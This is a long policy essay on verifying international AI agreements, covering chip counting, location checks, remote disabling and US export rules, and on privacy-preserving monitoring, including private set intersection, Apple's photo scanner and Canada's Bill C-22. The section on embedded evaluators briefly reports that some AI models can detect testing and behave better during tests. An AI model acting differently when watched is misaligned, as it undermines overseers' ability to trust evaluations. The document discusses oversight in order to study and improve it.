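The least intrusive checks are counting chips and reading electricity meters. Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024) think that international inspectors could start immediately, visiting data centres to count the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none are removed. Power readings are less precise. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady load of 150 kilowatts, but a climate simulation can look much the same on a meter. Ansari found no published study of how often other work would be mistaken for AI training based on power readings. A regulator learns from these checks how big and how busy a company's facilities are, but nothing about individuals. The main danger is military or commercial. A list of data centres can be used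 to choose targets, and one of the plans Barnett and colleagues review relies on states threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects.

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, and regulators could require those providers to check who owns and runs each customer and what it wants the computing power for. Banks already make similar checks under "know your customer" rules. Ansari describes a proposal in which the provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and sets warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Customers could get round this by splitting their work among several providers, so a regulator would want to combine the records. The combined file would show which firms, universities and campaign groups do large-scale AI work, and a government could use it to cut off its critics' access to computing power. Google and Microsoft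 both provide cloud computing and develop AI, so they might learn about a rival's plans from these checks.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to check where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. A signal in optical cable covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. A slow connection can make the chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer. The check depends on a secret key inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts it can fake the location, for instance by having a computer in Malaysia answer for a chip in China. The chipmaker or regulator learns only the equipment's rough position. That is hardly sensitive for a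 rack in a data centre, but a laptop's position would usually reveal its owner's.

Workload classification means estimating what kind of job chips are running from their power use, network traffic and activity levels. Classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. If the error rate were the same for ordinary jobs, the software would wrongly flag 500 of every 10,000. A wrong flag would at least lead to a question to a company rather than a police visit to someone's home. The cloud provider or inspector running the software would learn when a developer was training a model and for how long, which could be enough to predict a product launch.

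Scher and Thiergart prefer a physical restriction that needs less guesswork and wouldn't require anyone to see the code. Inspectors could group chips in sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside the set and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections would be fast enough to send text to users, but too slow to exchange the huge volumes of adjustments that chips have to share when many of them train one model.

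Logs built into the hardware would go further. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but these are debugging tools, and Ansari thinks a determined cheat could manipulate them. A sturdier design, FlexHEG, puts a second processor next to the AI chip in a sealed enclosure, where it can monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip. With a simple counter, the regulator would learn only how much computing took place, but FlexHEG can also save snapshots of the chip's memory. If the chip is running a chatbot, that memory holds its users' conversations. Whoever controls the second processor could copy those conversations, or the model itself.

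A verifier could also re-run part of the work. The data centre would keep a register of its jobs, and the verifier would repeat a sample of them elsewhere and compare the results. If a company had falsified 50 of 1,000 entries, repeating 60 at random would catch at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time, provided that repetition always exposes a false entry. The company would then have to show that the unverified hours are too few for a forbidden run. A 10^25 FLOP run on H100s would use nearly all of the 7.2 million chip-hours that 10,000 chips supply in a month, so a company that could account for 7 million of them would have too few left for such a run. Re-running provides strong evidence, but the verifier sees code and training data, and also users' conversations if the job was to respond to them. Scher and Thiergart therefore want the re-running to happen in a data centre that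 both sides trust, which they call "a tall order".

Remote disabling, by contrast, reveals little but gives whoever controls it a great deal of power. In one design, a chip works only while it has a valid licence, with a usage allowance that falls with each calculation. Ansari reports that the circuits for this would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100 chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the Illinois congressman Bill Foster plans to propose a similar scheme next year, in which advanced processors would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. The holder of the licensing keys could stop a dangerous training run, but could also shut down the computers of a foreign government, a competitor or a newspaper.

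### American rules in December 2026

The United States is introducing location and identity checks to keep advanced chips from China, not to make AI safe. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 the Act got the last approval it needed to be included in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to vote on that bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. The Act would accept site inspections or sworn statements as well as signals from the chip, and it would not let anyone switch off a chip found in the wrong place.

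The identity rules are already in force. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule on renting chips remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Those companies' subsidiaries count too. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and it applies across data centres that share work. At the rate assumed above, 750 chips would take more than a year to reach the EU's threshold, so the American rule covers fairly small clusters.

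Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. If the data centre refuses to provide the information, the law presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

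BIS may not have the authority for this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency used to advise companies that renting out computing power fell outside its regulations, and that it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill that would expand its authority. BIS now also claims that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this claim, which creates a due process problem for any company that relied on the earlier advice.

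BIS (2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from getting around existing export restrictions. Neither measure involves checking whether a model is dangerous, and an American company that trained a dangerous model in Texas could comply with both. But the measures are a useful test of whether governments can make these checks work at all.

The chipmakers' position has changed quickly. In August 2025 Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia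 has not confirmed his account.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress about chips that had reached China. The software verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, for audits by the Commerce Department. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia supports a law to explicitly authorise the remote-access rules. The company will also visit sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply. Nvidia has not withdrawn its objection to kill switches,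 but it has accepted tracking for at least some customers, which makes the industry's claim that tracking might be impossible hard to believe.

### What if small computers are enough?

All these checks avoid monitoring the public only as long as dangerous AI work needs large data centres. If the computing power needed for a given model halved every year (an invented rate), a job that now takes 10,000 chips for a month would take about ten chips for a month after ten years. A regulator who kept the same threshold would miss that job, and one who lowered it to keep up would soon be inspecting university departments and small businesses.

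A treaty restricting AI training could speed up its move to smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to train in a few large data centres if nobody restricts them, because that is efficient. Once an agreement forbids training, a government that wants to cheat has a reason to spread the work over many smaller sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor "even relatively small data centers".

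Developers can also improve an AI system without a bigger training run. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small model can match a larger one if it does more computing when it answers a question, for example by producing many attempts and combining them. With one such technique, Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), performed about as well as OpenAI's much more expensive o3-mini. A good home computer can run a model of that size. Neither model is close to the frontier today, so this result doesn't mean that a home computer can run a catastrophically dangerous model. However, Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best models that anyone can download are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model became dangerous, the public might have a comparable one within a year.

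Inspecting chips would then help much less, because the danger would come from using the model, not training it. Scher and Thiergart already consider monitoring every running copy of a deployed model critical for many purposes. Doing that properly would probably require knowing something about what people ask the model.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation, wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. Barnett and colleagues, who work there, address home computers most directly, writing that consumer computers would "hopefully" be exempt from monitoring. The exemption would end if sufficiently advanced models had already spread, or if dangerous work needed very little computing power. In that case, their options include limiting sales of personal computers and gaming chips, and making monitoring compulsory for some of them. They rate this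 option as technically immature, with no working prototype.

The Chip Security Act shows how easily a legal definition can include consumer products. As introduced, the bill covered export categories that include the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, according to PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high-end GPUs*.

Barnett and colleagues argue that worries about intrusion are a reason to start early. Once a dangerous system has spread, governments would need much more invasive measures to control it, if they could control it at all, so monitoring a few data centres now might spare everyone else from being monitored later. This is persuasive if early monitoring slows the spread. But if efficiency improves anyway and nobody stops the publication of models, the public could end up with both kinds of monitoring. Nearly everyone whose home computer was searched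 would be harmless, since owning a fast gaming computer is hardly any evidence that somebody is dangerous.

### Restricting research and publication

Chip controls work less well if researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. Barnett and colleagues therefore list measures against the research itself. Governments could define and ban certain lines of work on algorithms, monitor AI researchers' computers, and track where key researchers are and whom they work for, to check that they haven't joined a secret project.

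A ban on a line of research restricts free inquiry, and if it covers publication it restricts free expression too. Monitoring researchers' computers intrudes on their privacy. Tracking their location and employers affects their freedom of movement and association, and it could go on for years without any suspicion of wrongdoing, just because they are good at designing algorithms. This is targeted monitoring based on risk, like the inspection of a virus laboratory, but it targets a person and continues after they leave work.

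Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking researchers, but say that secure location tracking for chips still lacks a working prototype. A government in a hurry might therefore start by tracking researchers. But not every plan requires tracking them. Barnett and colleagues also describe a worldwide halt to producing new AI chips, which other countries could verify from satellite images and electricity use. Restrictions on research would be helpful for this plan but perhaps not necessary.

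The ban would be hard to define. A method that halves the cost of training helps a hospital as much as a weapons programme, and a vague rule would discourage a lot of harmless work. Enforcement can also fail in the way Bostrom expected Szilard's secrecy to fail. In 1979 the US government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after other people published similar information.

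Restrictions on releasing models are narrower and easier to define. A company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't recall them, and users can remove the safeguards, which is a good argument for testing before release. But a ban on releasing weights would shut out independent researchers, who can study an open model without asking its maker for permission. The United States recently loosened its restrictions when the BIS rule of November 2026 removed an export category for certain AI model weights. The Biden administration had created the category in January 2025, but nobody had enforced it.

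### Evaluators and whistleblowers inside the companies

Chip records can't show whether a model is deceptive or how a company responds when a test goes badly. Checking either requires someone inside the company. Barnett and colleagues suggest permanent audit teams at AI developers, similar to the compliance monitors that work inside financial firms. An external auditor visits from time to time to compare what the company does with its written rules, while an embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and see how the company uses it before release. Observing models outside formal tests matters because some can now detect when they are being tested and may behave better during the test. Bengio and colleagues add that developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and want independent evaluators to have secure access.

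Leading AI companies promised outside oversight in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to admitting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. How much the evaluators can achieve will depend on who chooses and pays them, and on whether they can report a problem without the company's permission.

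This kind of monitoring still intrudes slightly on the public's privacy, because a company's internal logs include its customers' conversations and an evaluator investigating misuse may need to read some of them. An evaluator checking a new model before release usually doesn't need to, so it makes sense to grant the two kinds of access separately.

Whistleblowing requires no new surveillance. Scher and Thiergart expect protected reporting channels and staff interviews to work well, because they have a long record in other fields and can help verify almost any claim, including claims about secret projects that counting chips would not reveal. Protecting whistleblowers also strengthens free expression. However, a company may start monitoring its employees more closely to find out who talked. Accusations can also be mistaken or malicious, so they should lead to an inspection before any penalty.

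### Trade secrets and the power to switch off chips

Companies object that inspectors could leak their algorithms or the design of their models. Regulators already handle such secrets when they inspect drug factories, for example, but the problem is much harder between countries, because an inspector may work for a rival government. Better hardware could eventually make it possible to prove a claim without revealing the work behind it, but Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the chips to spread. Scher and Thiergart reply that physical access can often replace the missing technology. So governments that want to start soon will have to let inspectors see more than they would like. Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that shows traces of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, because no chip can resist every attack by a state.

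A second objection is that control over chips gives too much power to the few countries that make them. The American rules are a fair example. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need licences for advanced chips, while companies headquartered in America are exempt there if they report their purchases. Another bill in the defence package, the Match Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

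Scher and Thiergart point out that concentration makes a treaty easier to verify, since fewer governments have to take part. But a country that expects to lose access has a strong reason to build its own chips, which would contain no American monitoring hardware. Ansari thinks the period in which concentration makes such controls possible is already shrinking. Mutual inspection would answer the objection better. It would require the United States to open its own data centres to foreign inspectors, which export controls don't.

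Nvidia opposes a disabling switch because, it argues, hackers would find it. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", the company said. This argument is strong against a secret switch but weaker against a documented mechanism that outside experts have tested, though attackers could still target it. Better security also won't stop the rightful operator from abusing the mechanism. To guard against that, a government could require several independent parties to agree before anyone sends the command to disable a chip, as Bostrom suggested for his surveillance system. If chips ran on expiring licences, the parties would also have to decide beforehand what happens if they disagree about a renewal. A smuggled chip would be useless once its licence ran out, but a hospital's chips would also stop if a political dispute held up the renewal.

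## Can a system reveal threats without revealing everything else?

An inspector who copies a chip's memory to see what a developer is training may also copy users' conversations, and a reviewer looking for one violent user reads the chats of many harmless ones. Structured transparency is an attempt to avoid this by designing an information flow so that agreed parties learn agreed facts and nothing else. If it works, governments and companies could get some of the benefits of monitoring while intruding much less on privacy.

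### Sniffer dogs and sealed letters

In a 2018 talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference in San Francisco, the researcher Ben Garfinkel described a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. The officer can find out by opening the bag, but then he also sees everything else in it. With a bomb-sniffing dog, he needs to open the bag only if the dog barks. The owner can hear whether it barked, so the officer can't easily lie about the result.

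A filter protects privacy only as well as it avoids false positives. Garfinkel's example assumes a dog that never makes a mistake. When a real dog barks at the wrong bag, the owner loses as much privacy as if there had been no dog. Software filters have the same problem. In the invented example of a billion chatbot users, reviewers would still read the conversations of about a million innocent people.

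Garfinkel thinks automation could make such filters common. Software can examine data first and blur faces or remove names before an official sees anything. One program is also easier to audit than thousands of officers who each use their own judgment, and a program has no former girlfriend to look up. (NSA staff apparently did this often enough to have a word for it, LOVEINT.)

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) explains why sharing information so often reveals too much. Once somebody has a copy, the owner can't control what they do with it. Facts also come in bundles, so a driving licence that proves someone's age also shows their address. A trusted overseer can help, but then also has the data and could misuse it. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and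 colleagues, 2023) adds that a recipient can't normally tell whether the sender altered the information before sharing it.

Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five components, which they illustrate with a letter:

- Input privacy lets someone process information without seeing it. The envelope does this for the postal worker.
- Output privacy stops the recipient from working back from the result to other facts. The writer leaves sensitive details out of the letter.
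- Input verification lets the recipient check where the information came from, as a signature does.
- Output verification lets the recipient check that the processing was correct. A wax seal shows that nobody opened the letter on the way.
- Flow governance determines who can change the arrangement. The letter travels in a safe, and only the recipient knows the combination.

Differential privacy, the main tool for output privacy, adds random noise to statistics so that one person's data has little effect on them. Formally, including or excluding that person can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, or about 11 per cent if ε is 0.1. This works well for counting flu cases, but it can't protect a person whom the system is supposed to name, because naming a suspect depends on that suspect's data.

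### Finding one phone at three robberies

Two men known as the High Country Bandits robbed 16 rural banks in Arizona and Colorado. A witness had noticed one of them using a mobile phone, so the FBI asked phone companies for "tower dumps", lists of every phone that had connected to the towers near three of the robberies. HuffPost's *Is Data Hoarding Necessary for Lawful Surveillance?* explains that the lists held about 150,000 numbers, and that the only number on all three belonged to one of the robbers.

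The FBI also received the numbers of roughly 149,999 other people. In *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, 2014), three computer scientists proposed a way to find the one number without exposing the rest. The technique is called private set intersection, because it computes the overlap of several sets while keeping their other members secret. Their follow-up, *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016), describes the steps:

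1. A repository stores the phone numbers only in encrypted form, locked with the keys of several government agencies. The authors suggest three, one for each branch of government. The encryption, called ElGamal, includes a random element, so the same number looks different on every list and nobody can match the entries.
2. The first agency removes its own layer of encryption from every entry and adds a layer of another kind, Pohlig-Hellman, using a temporary secret key. It passes the lists to the second agency, which does the same, and then to the third.
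3. Only the new layers are left. They have no random element, so the same phone number now produces the same unreadable string on every list, and the agencies can see which strings appear on all three.
4. If there are far more matches than expected, any agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody can read any of the numbers. Otherwise the agencies decrypt only the matches.

The second step works because the layers of encryption can be removed in any order. In Pohlig-Hellman encryption, an agency with the secret key k raises a number m to the power k and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. After three agencies do this, the result is the remainder of m^(k₁k₂k₃), whatever order they went in. A single agency can't encrypt a journalist's number and look for it on the lists, because it would need the other two keys.

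The first version took 116.2 minutes to process 150,000 entries, and the second took 10.5 minutes with better hardware and parallel processing. Even a two-hour wait would hardly matter in a bank robbery investigation.

| | Ordinary tower dumps | Encrypted overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers that investigators can read | about 150,000 | 1 |
| What they learn about everybody else | each number and the robbery it was near | how many entries there were, and how many lists each was on |
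| Who can stop a search that is too broad | the judge, before the data arrives | any participating agency, before anyone reads a number |
| Who can use the other numbers later | anyone with access to the file | nobody, unless all the agencies cooperate |

A judge could also write limits into the warrant, such as a maximum number of matches. HuffPost gives the example of three tower dumps that coincide with three Justin Bieber concerts. Thousands of teenage fans might be on all three lists, so the search would exceed the maximum and stop without revealing anyone.

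A match still doesn't prove guilt. If each list held 50,000 phones chosen at random from a region with 5 million, a given phone would have a one in a million chance of being on all three, so about five would match by coincidence. Real journeys aren't random, though. A driver who delivers cash to rural banks might match for an innocent reason, and the protocol doesn't protect that driver.

Segal and colleagues also adapted the method to contact chaining, in which investigators use phone records to find the people a suspect called, the people they called, and so on. If everyone has 30 contacts, three steps bring in about 27,000 people. A popular pizzeria could link half a town to the suspect, so the warrant sets a maximum number of contacts, and the search doesn't continue through phone numbers that exceed it. In a test with data from a Slovak social network, collecting 27,338 encrypted entries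 took under two minutes. The agencies would then compare these entries with another list, such as a tower dump, and decrypt only the overlap. This protects nearly all of the 27,000, but people can still come under suspicion partly because of whom they know, as they did with Chicago's heat list.

All of this assumes that the agencies don't all collude, and that the phone companies supply their records honestly and don't leak them to an agency. Segal and colleagues write that if all the agencies colluded, the public would be no better off than it is now.

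### Does a search count if nobody reads the results?

American law may not accept the encrypted version either. On 5 August 2026 Carlton Reeves, a federal judge in Mississippi, ruled that no tower dump warrant can satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. According to Arnold & Porter's *Signal Lost* (2026), the government had narrowed its request to 10 to 30 minutes of records from each of six places, and wanted only phones that had connected to at least two of the towers. Reeves held that these limits didn't help, because the phone companies would still have to search everybody's records to find the overlap.

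On that reasoning, encrypting the lists wouldn't help much, since a computer would still process every entry. The cryptography may also be unnecessary for the narrowed request, because each phone company could search its own records and hand over only the matches. The protocol's main advantages over this simpler method are that the companies wouldn't need to keep readable records and that no agency could ignore the judge's limit without help from the others.

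The decision does not bind other courts, and some have accepted warrants of this kind. Reeves's position is stricter than that of the European Court of Human Rights in *Big Brother Watch*. Under the European approach, judges assessing proportionality should count it in a system's favour if its design keeps people from reading the data.

### An AI between the data and the officials

Private set intersection answers one narrow question. Eric Drexler, the engineer who proposed the name "structured transparency", describes a much more general toolkit of six mechanisms in *Security without Dystopia* (Drexler, 2024). He says little about how officials might get around them, but each has a fairly obvious weakness.

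| Mechanism | What it does | How officials could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Removes names and other identifying details | Match the remaining details with another database |
| Query budget | Limits the number of searches | Spend the budget on a few critics |
| Query filters | Block forbidden kinds of question | Ask a permitted question that picks out the same people |
| Time windows | Open records only for a limited time, or only after a delay | Copy the records while they are open |
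| Automated pattern discovery | Lets an AI examine raw data and report only what matches a pattern of concern | Change the pattern |
| Revocable multi-party permission | Requires several parties to agree, and lets overseers withdraw access | Appoint allies to all the posts |

Drexler suggests combining the mechanisms to look for plans for hijackings, bombs or bioterrorism. AI systems inside a secure boundary would have access to "rich information sources" and could follow any clue, but would report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators could ask a limited number of questions about a particular case. Substantial evidence of a serious threat would unlock more data, much as a subpoena does, and the relevant part would go to officials who could act on it.

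Drexler says this would reliably preclude mass surveillance. It would still be mass monitoring, because the AI would examine data about everyone, but it could stop officials from browsing that data. That would be a big improvement on a database that thousands of analysts can search. It would also be stricter than OpenAI's present procedure, which lets staff read a flagged conversation without outside approval.

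Drexler doesn't explain who would decide what counts as a threat. His examples are easy because nearly everyone wants to stop hijackings. An AI would also have to distinguish real threats from thrillers, bad jokes and revenge fantasies. Human reviewers find this hard too, as OpenAI's disagreement over the Tumbler Ridge account showed. A legislature could list the relevant crimes, but somebody would still have to decide how much evidence justified a report, and that decision would largely determine how many innocent people the system exposed.

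The definition would also be easy to change. A dog that has learned to smell explosives can't find leaflets. An AI that can recognise a bomb plot can probably recognise plans for a strike, and redirecting it might take only a new sentence in its instructions. A good design would therefore require several independent parties to approve any change to the definition, not just each request for data. It would help to publish the definition too, although that might make it easier to evade. (Cryptographers are working on proofs that an agency followed an approved rule without revealing the rule itself.)

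A monitoring system will sometimes report innocent people. If officials receive only a name and the words "suspected bomb plot", they can't tell whether the person is planning an attack or writing a novel, and they may send the police to find out. If they also receive the evidence, they read an innocent person's private messages. Leaving out context can also be unfair to the accused, as the Brazilian farmer's lawyer argued about the missing ChatGPT replies. The least bad solution may be to let a reviewer with no power to arrest anyone see the full context and dismiss mistaken reports before the police learn the name.

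Drexler acknowledges that bigger systems are more complex, offer more points of attack and are harder to trust. He gives no error rates, so readers can't estimate how many people a system like his would wrongly expose. A repository of nearly everything about everyone would also be extremely attractive to foreign intelligence services, however well its filters worked.

### Scanning on the user's own phone

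Only the sender and the recipient can decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages, so on-device scanning checks the content on the user's phone before the phone encrypts it. To find copies of known abuse images, the phone uses the same kind of hash matching that PhotoDNA uses on a company's servers.

In August 2021 Apple announced a scanner for photographs that American users were about to upload to iCloud, its storage service. The scanner didn't cover messages, and Apple could already read photographs in iCloud. But the scanner would run on the phone, so the same approach could have worked with encrypted storage.

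Apple's design used a form of private set intersection, with the user's photographs as one set and known abuse images as the other. The phone held hashes of the abuse images in a scrambled form that the user couldn't read. The phone couldn't tell whether a photograph matched, and it attached an encrypted "voucher" to each upload. Apple could open the vouchers of matching photographs only after an account had about 30 matches. A reviewer would then look at low-resolution copies and, if they showed abuse, report the user to NCMEC.

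The threshold was enforced mathematically, so Apple's staff couldn't simply ignore it. Each matching voucher supplied one point on a secret curve, a polynomial of degree 29, and the key was the height at which the curve crossed the vertical axis. Reconstructing the curve takes 30 points, and fewer reveal nothing about where it crosses the axis.

A threshold like this makes accidental flags extremely unlikely. If one harmless photograph in a million matches by mistake, someone who uploads 100,000 would have 0.1 false matches on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting 30 is less than one in 10^60. Apple's estimate was much more cautious, at one wrongly flagged account in a trillion per year.

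Deliberate false matches are easier to produce. Within weeks, programmers had extracted Apple's hashing software from the iPhone and made different pictures with the same hash. An attacker might send a victim harmless-looking pictures that the scanner would flag. Apple replied that a second, secret hash on its servers and the human review would catch such pictures.

Fourteen security researchers raised broader objections in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They argued that offenders could study the scanner on their own phones and learn to evade it, while everyone else would carry software that might have security flaws. Users also couldn't see what was on the list. A government could order a company to add a banned cartoon or a protest photograph, and the software would look for it in the same way.

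Apple had a fair reply to some of this. A company that scans photographs on its own servers can look at all of them, whereas Apple would have learned almost nothing about those that didn't match. It also promised to use only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in different countries, and to refuse government demands to search for other material. But a scanner on the phone can potentially reach everything stored there, not just what the user has sent to a server. Only Apple's policy would have limited the scanner to iCloud uploads. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later explained that scanning could give data thieves new openings and lead to demands for wider surveillance.

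Two Princeton researchers, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, had built a similar system before Apple's announcement and warned publicly that governments could repurpose it for censorship. With Sarah Scheffler, they then looked for ways to let the public check the list without seeing the images. Their *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023) proposes three safeguards. Outside groups could certify that they had approved the whole list. The company could prove that a particular lawful picture wasn't on it. Users would eventually find out if the system had wrongly matched their content.

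These safeguards would make secret additions much harder. But somebody has to think of the protest photograph before asking for proof that it isn't on the list, and the outside groups can't help if a government pressures or chooses them. The method also needs a list. Grooming detection has none, so an outsider could test it on examples but couldn't inspect everything it might flag.

### Encryption in Strasbourg and Ottawa

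The European Court of Human Rights considered compulsory decryption in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). Russia's security service had ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six users suspected of terrorism-related activity. Telegram refused, saying it couldn't do this without weakening encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, another Telegram user, challenged the order.

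The Court found that Russia had violated the right to private life. It held that a legal duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it risked forcing companies to weaken encryption for all users. The judges also objected to Russia's blanket storage of communications and the weak controls on access to it. The case didn't concern on-device scanning, which supporters can say leaves the encryption intact. But I think the Court's reasoning favours opponents, who can reply that scanning, like weakened encryption, affects every user in order to reach a few.

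*Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, 2019) proposes a way for police to unlock a suspect's seized phone without making it easy to unlock millions. Each phone secretly picks other phones at random as its "delegates". To unlock it, the police need approval from a group of custodians, which might include courts, universities and civil rights organisations, before they can identify the delegates. They then have to find enough of those phones in person and get their owners' cooperation. This is deliberately laborious, and it means members of the public know when the police use the power. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler don't want a law requiring such access. Their scheme limits how many phones the police can search, but once a phone is open they can see everything on it. On-device scanning has the opposite problem, because it reveals little about most people but takes almost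 no extra effort to extend to another million phones.

Canada's Bill C-22 shows how much can depend on the definition of a back door. The government introduced it in March 2026, after dropping a broader version from an earlier bill. According to Mondaq's *Bill C‑22*, the first part concerns police and intelligence access to data, and the second requires electronic service providers to make that access possible. Michael Geist, a law professor and one of the bill's most persistent critics, writes in *Could Bill C-22 Make Canadians Less Safe?* (2026) that "core providers", which the government would name later, could have to build and maintain tools to extract information for the authorities. He adds that a minister could impose the same duties on other providers with the Intelligence Commissioner's approval.

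Providers wouldn't have to introduce a "systemic vulnerability", which the first draft defined as a weakness that creates a substantial risk of unauthorised access to secure information. In June, the House of Commons changed "substantial" to "credible" and tied the test to international technical standards, according to Geist's *Midnight Madness* (2026). It also added that a flaw exposing only a target's data isn't systemic. But if a company has to build a method for opening one customer's account on demand, the same method may work on any other account, so whether it exposes only the target's data depends on who can use it.

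Under another June amendment, the bill doesn't compel a provider to decrypt a user's data unless the provider supplied the encryption and holds the key. This should protect services that don't hold their users' keys. But it doesn't clearly prevent an order to redesign a service, and a ban on compelled decryption wouldn't by itself cover software that copies a message before the phone encrypts it. Senator Yuen Pau Woo tried to close the gap with an amendment to prevent the second part of the bill from being used to make providers circumvent, remove or weaken any electronic protection.

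The Senate rejected his amendment 49 to 13 and passed the bill 58 to 6 on 3 December 2026. Geist's *I Obviously Believe It Can* (2026) reports that the bill's supporters called the amendment both unnecessary and harmful to lawful access. Those arguments are hard to reconcile, because if the bill already rules out weakening encryption, saying so again shouldn't hinder lawful access.

The Canadian government says critics have misread its lawful-access bill. In The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access*, a spokesman for Public Safety Minister Gary Anandasangaree describes a "safe bridge" over which companies deliver lawfully requested data to the authorities, with nobody breaking in from outside. He also points out that Canada is the only G7 country without a lawful-access law, and the government cites a wave of extortion threats sent through WhatsApp. Those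 crimes are real, but a company can hand over the contents of end-to-end encrypted messages only from a point where they are readable. The Internet Society's Natalie Campbell argues that criminals could exploit any such access. Signal, an encrypted messaging service, has threatened to leave Canada, according to Geist's *The Lawful Access Two-Headed Surveillance Monster* (2026).

The bill also lets the government require core providers to keep metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, for up to six months, down from a year in the original version. This is close to the opposite of structured transparency, because it creates a large store of data about people nobody suspects and then relies on rules about access. Geist's *Doubling Down on Metadata* (2026) reports that a Senate committee added a requirement that measures be "necessary and proportionate" but defeated an amendment that would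 have limited retention to data companies already collect.

After the Senate vote, the bill went back to the House. HeadTopics' *Gary Anandasangaree Rejects Key Senate Amendments to Bill C-22* reports that the minister accepted a ban on forcing companies to install government surveillance tools directly in their systems, and agreed to consult technical advisers when a company asks. But he rejected annual statistics on how often the authorities order companies to disclose customer information. Global News' *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes* reports that a review agency must examine ministerial orders within 30 days, so secret orders can still get some independent scrutiny. However, that agency told MPs in the spring that it lacked the access it needed to do its job.

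### False positives, bad laws and new purposes

Cryptography can hide the data of people who don't match, but it can't ensure that a match indicates a threat. It may even make missed threats harder to find, because nobody can easily check the entries that the system left out if they can't read them.

Such a system can also enforce a bad law as easily as a good one. The protocol that found one phone at three bank robberies could find everyone who attended three demonstrations. Trask and colleagues accept this, calling their tools "morally agnostic". They give the example of a company that analyses users' encrypted data without seeing it, then uses the results to manipulate them, leaving them worse off even though their data stays secret.

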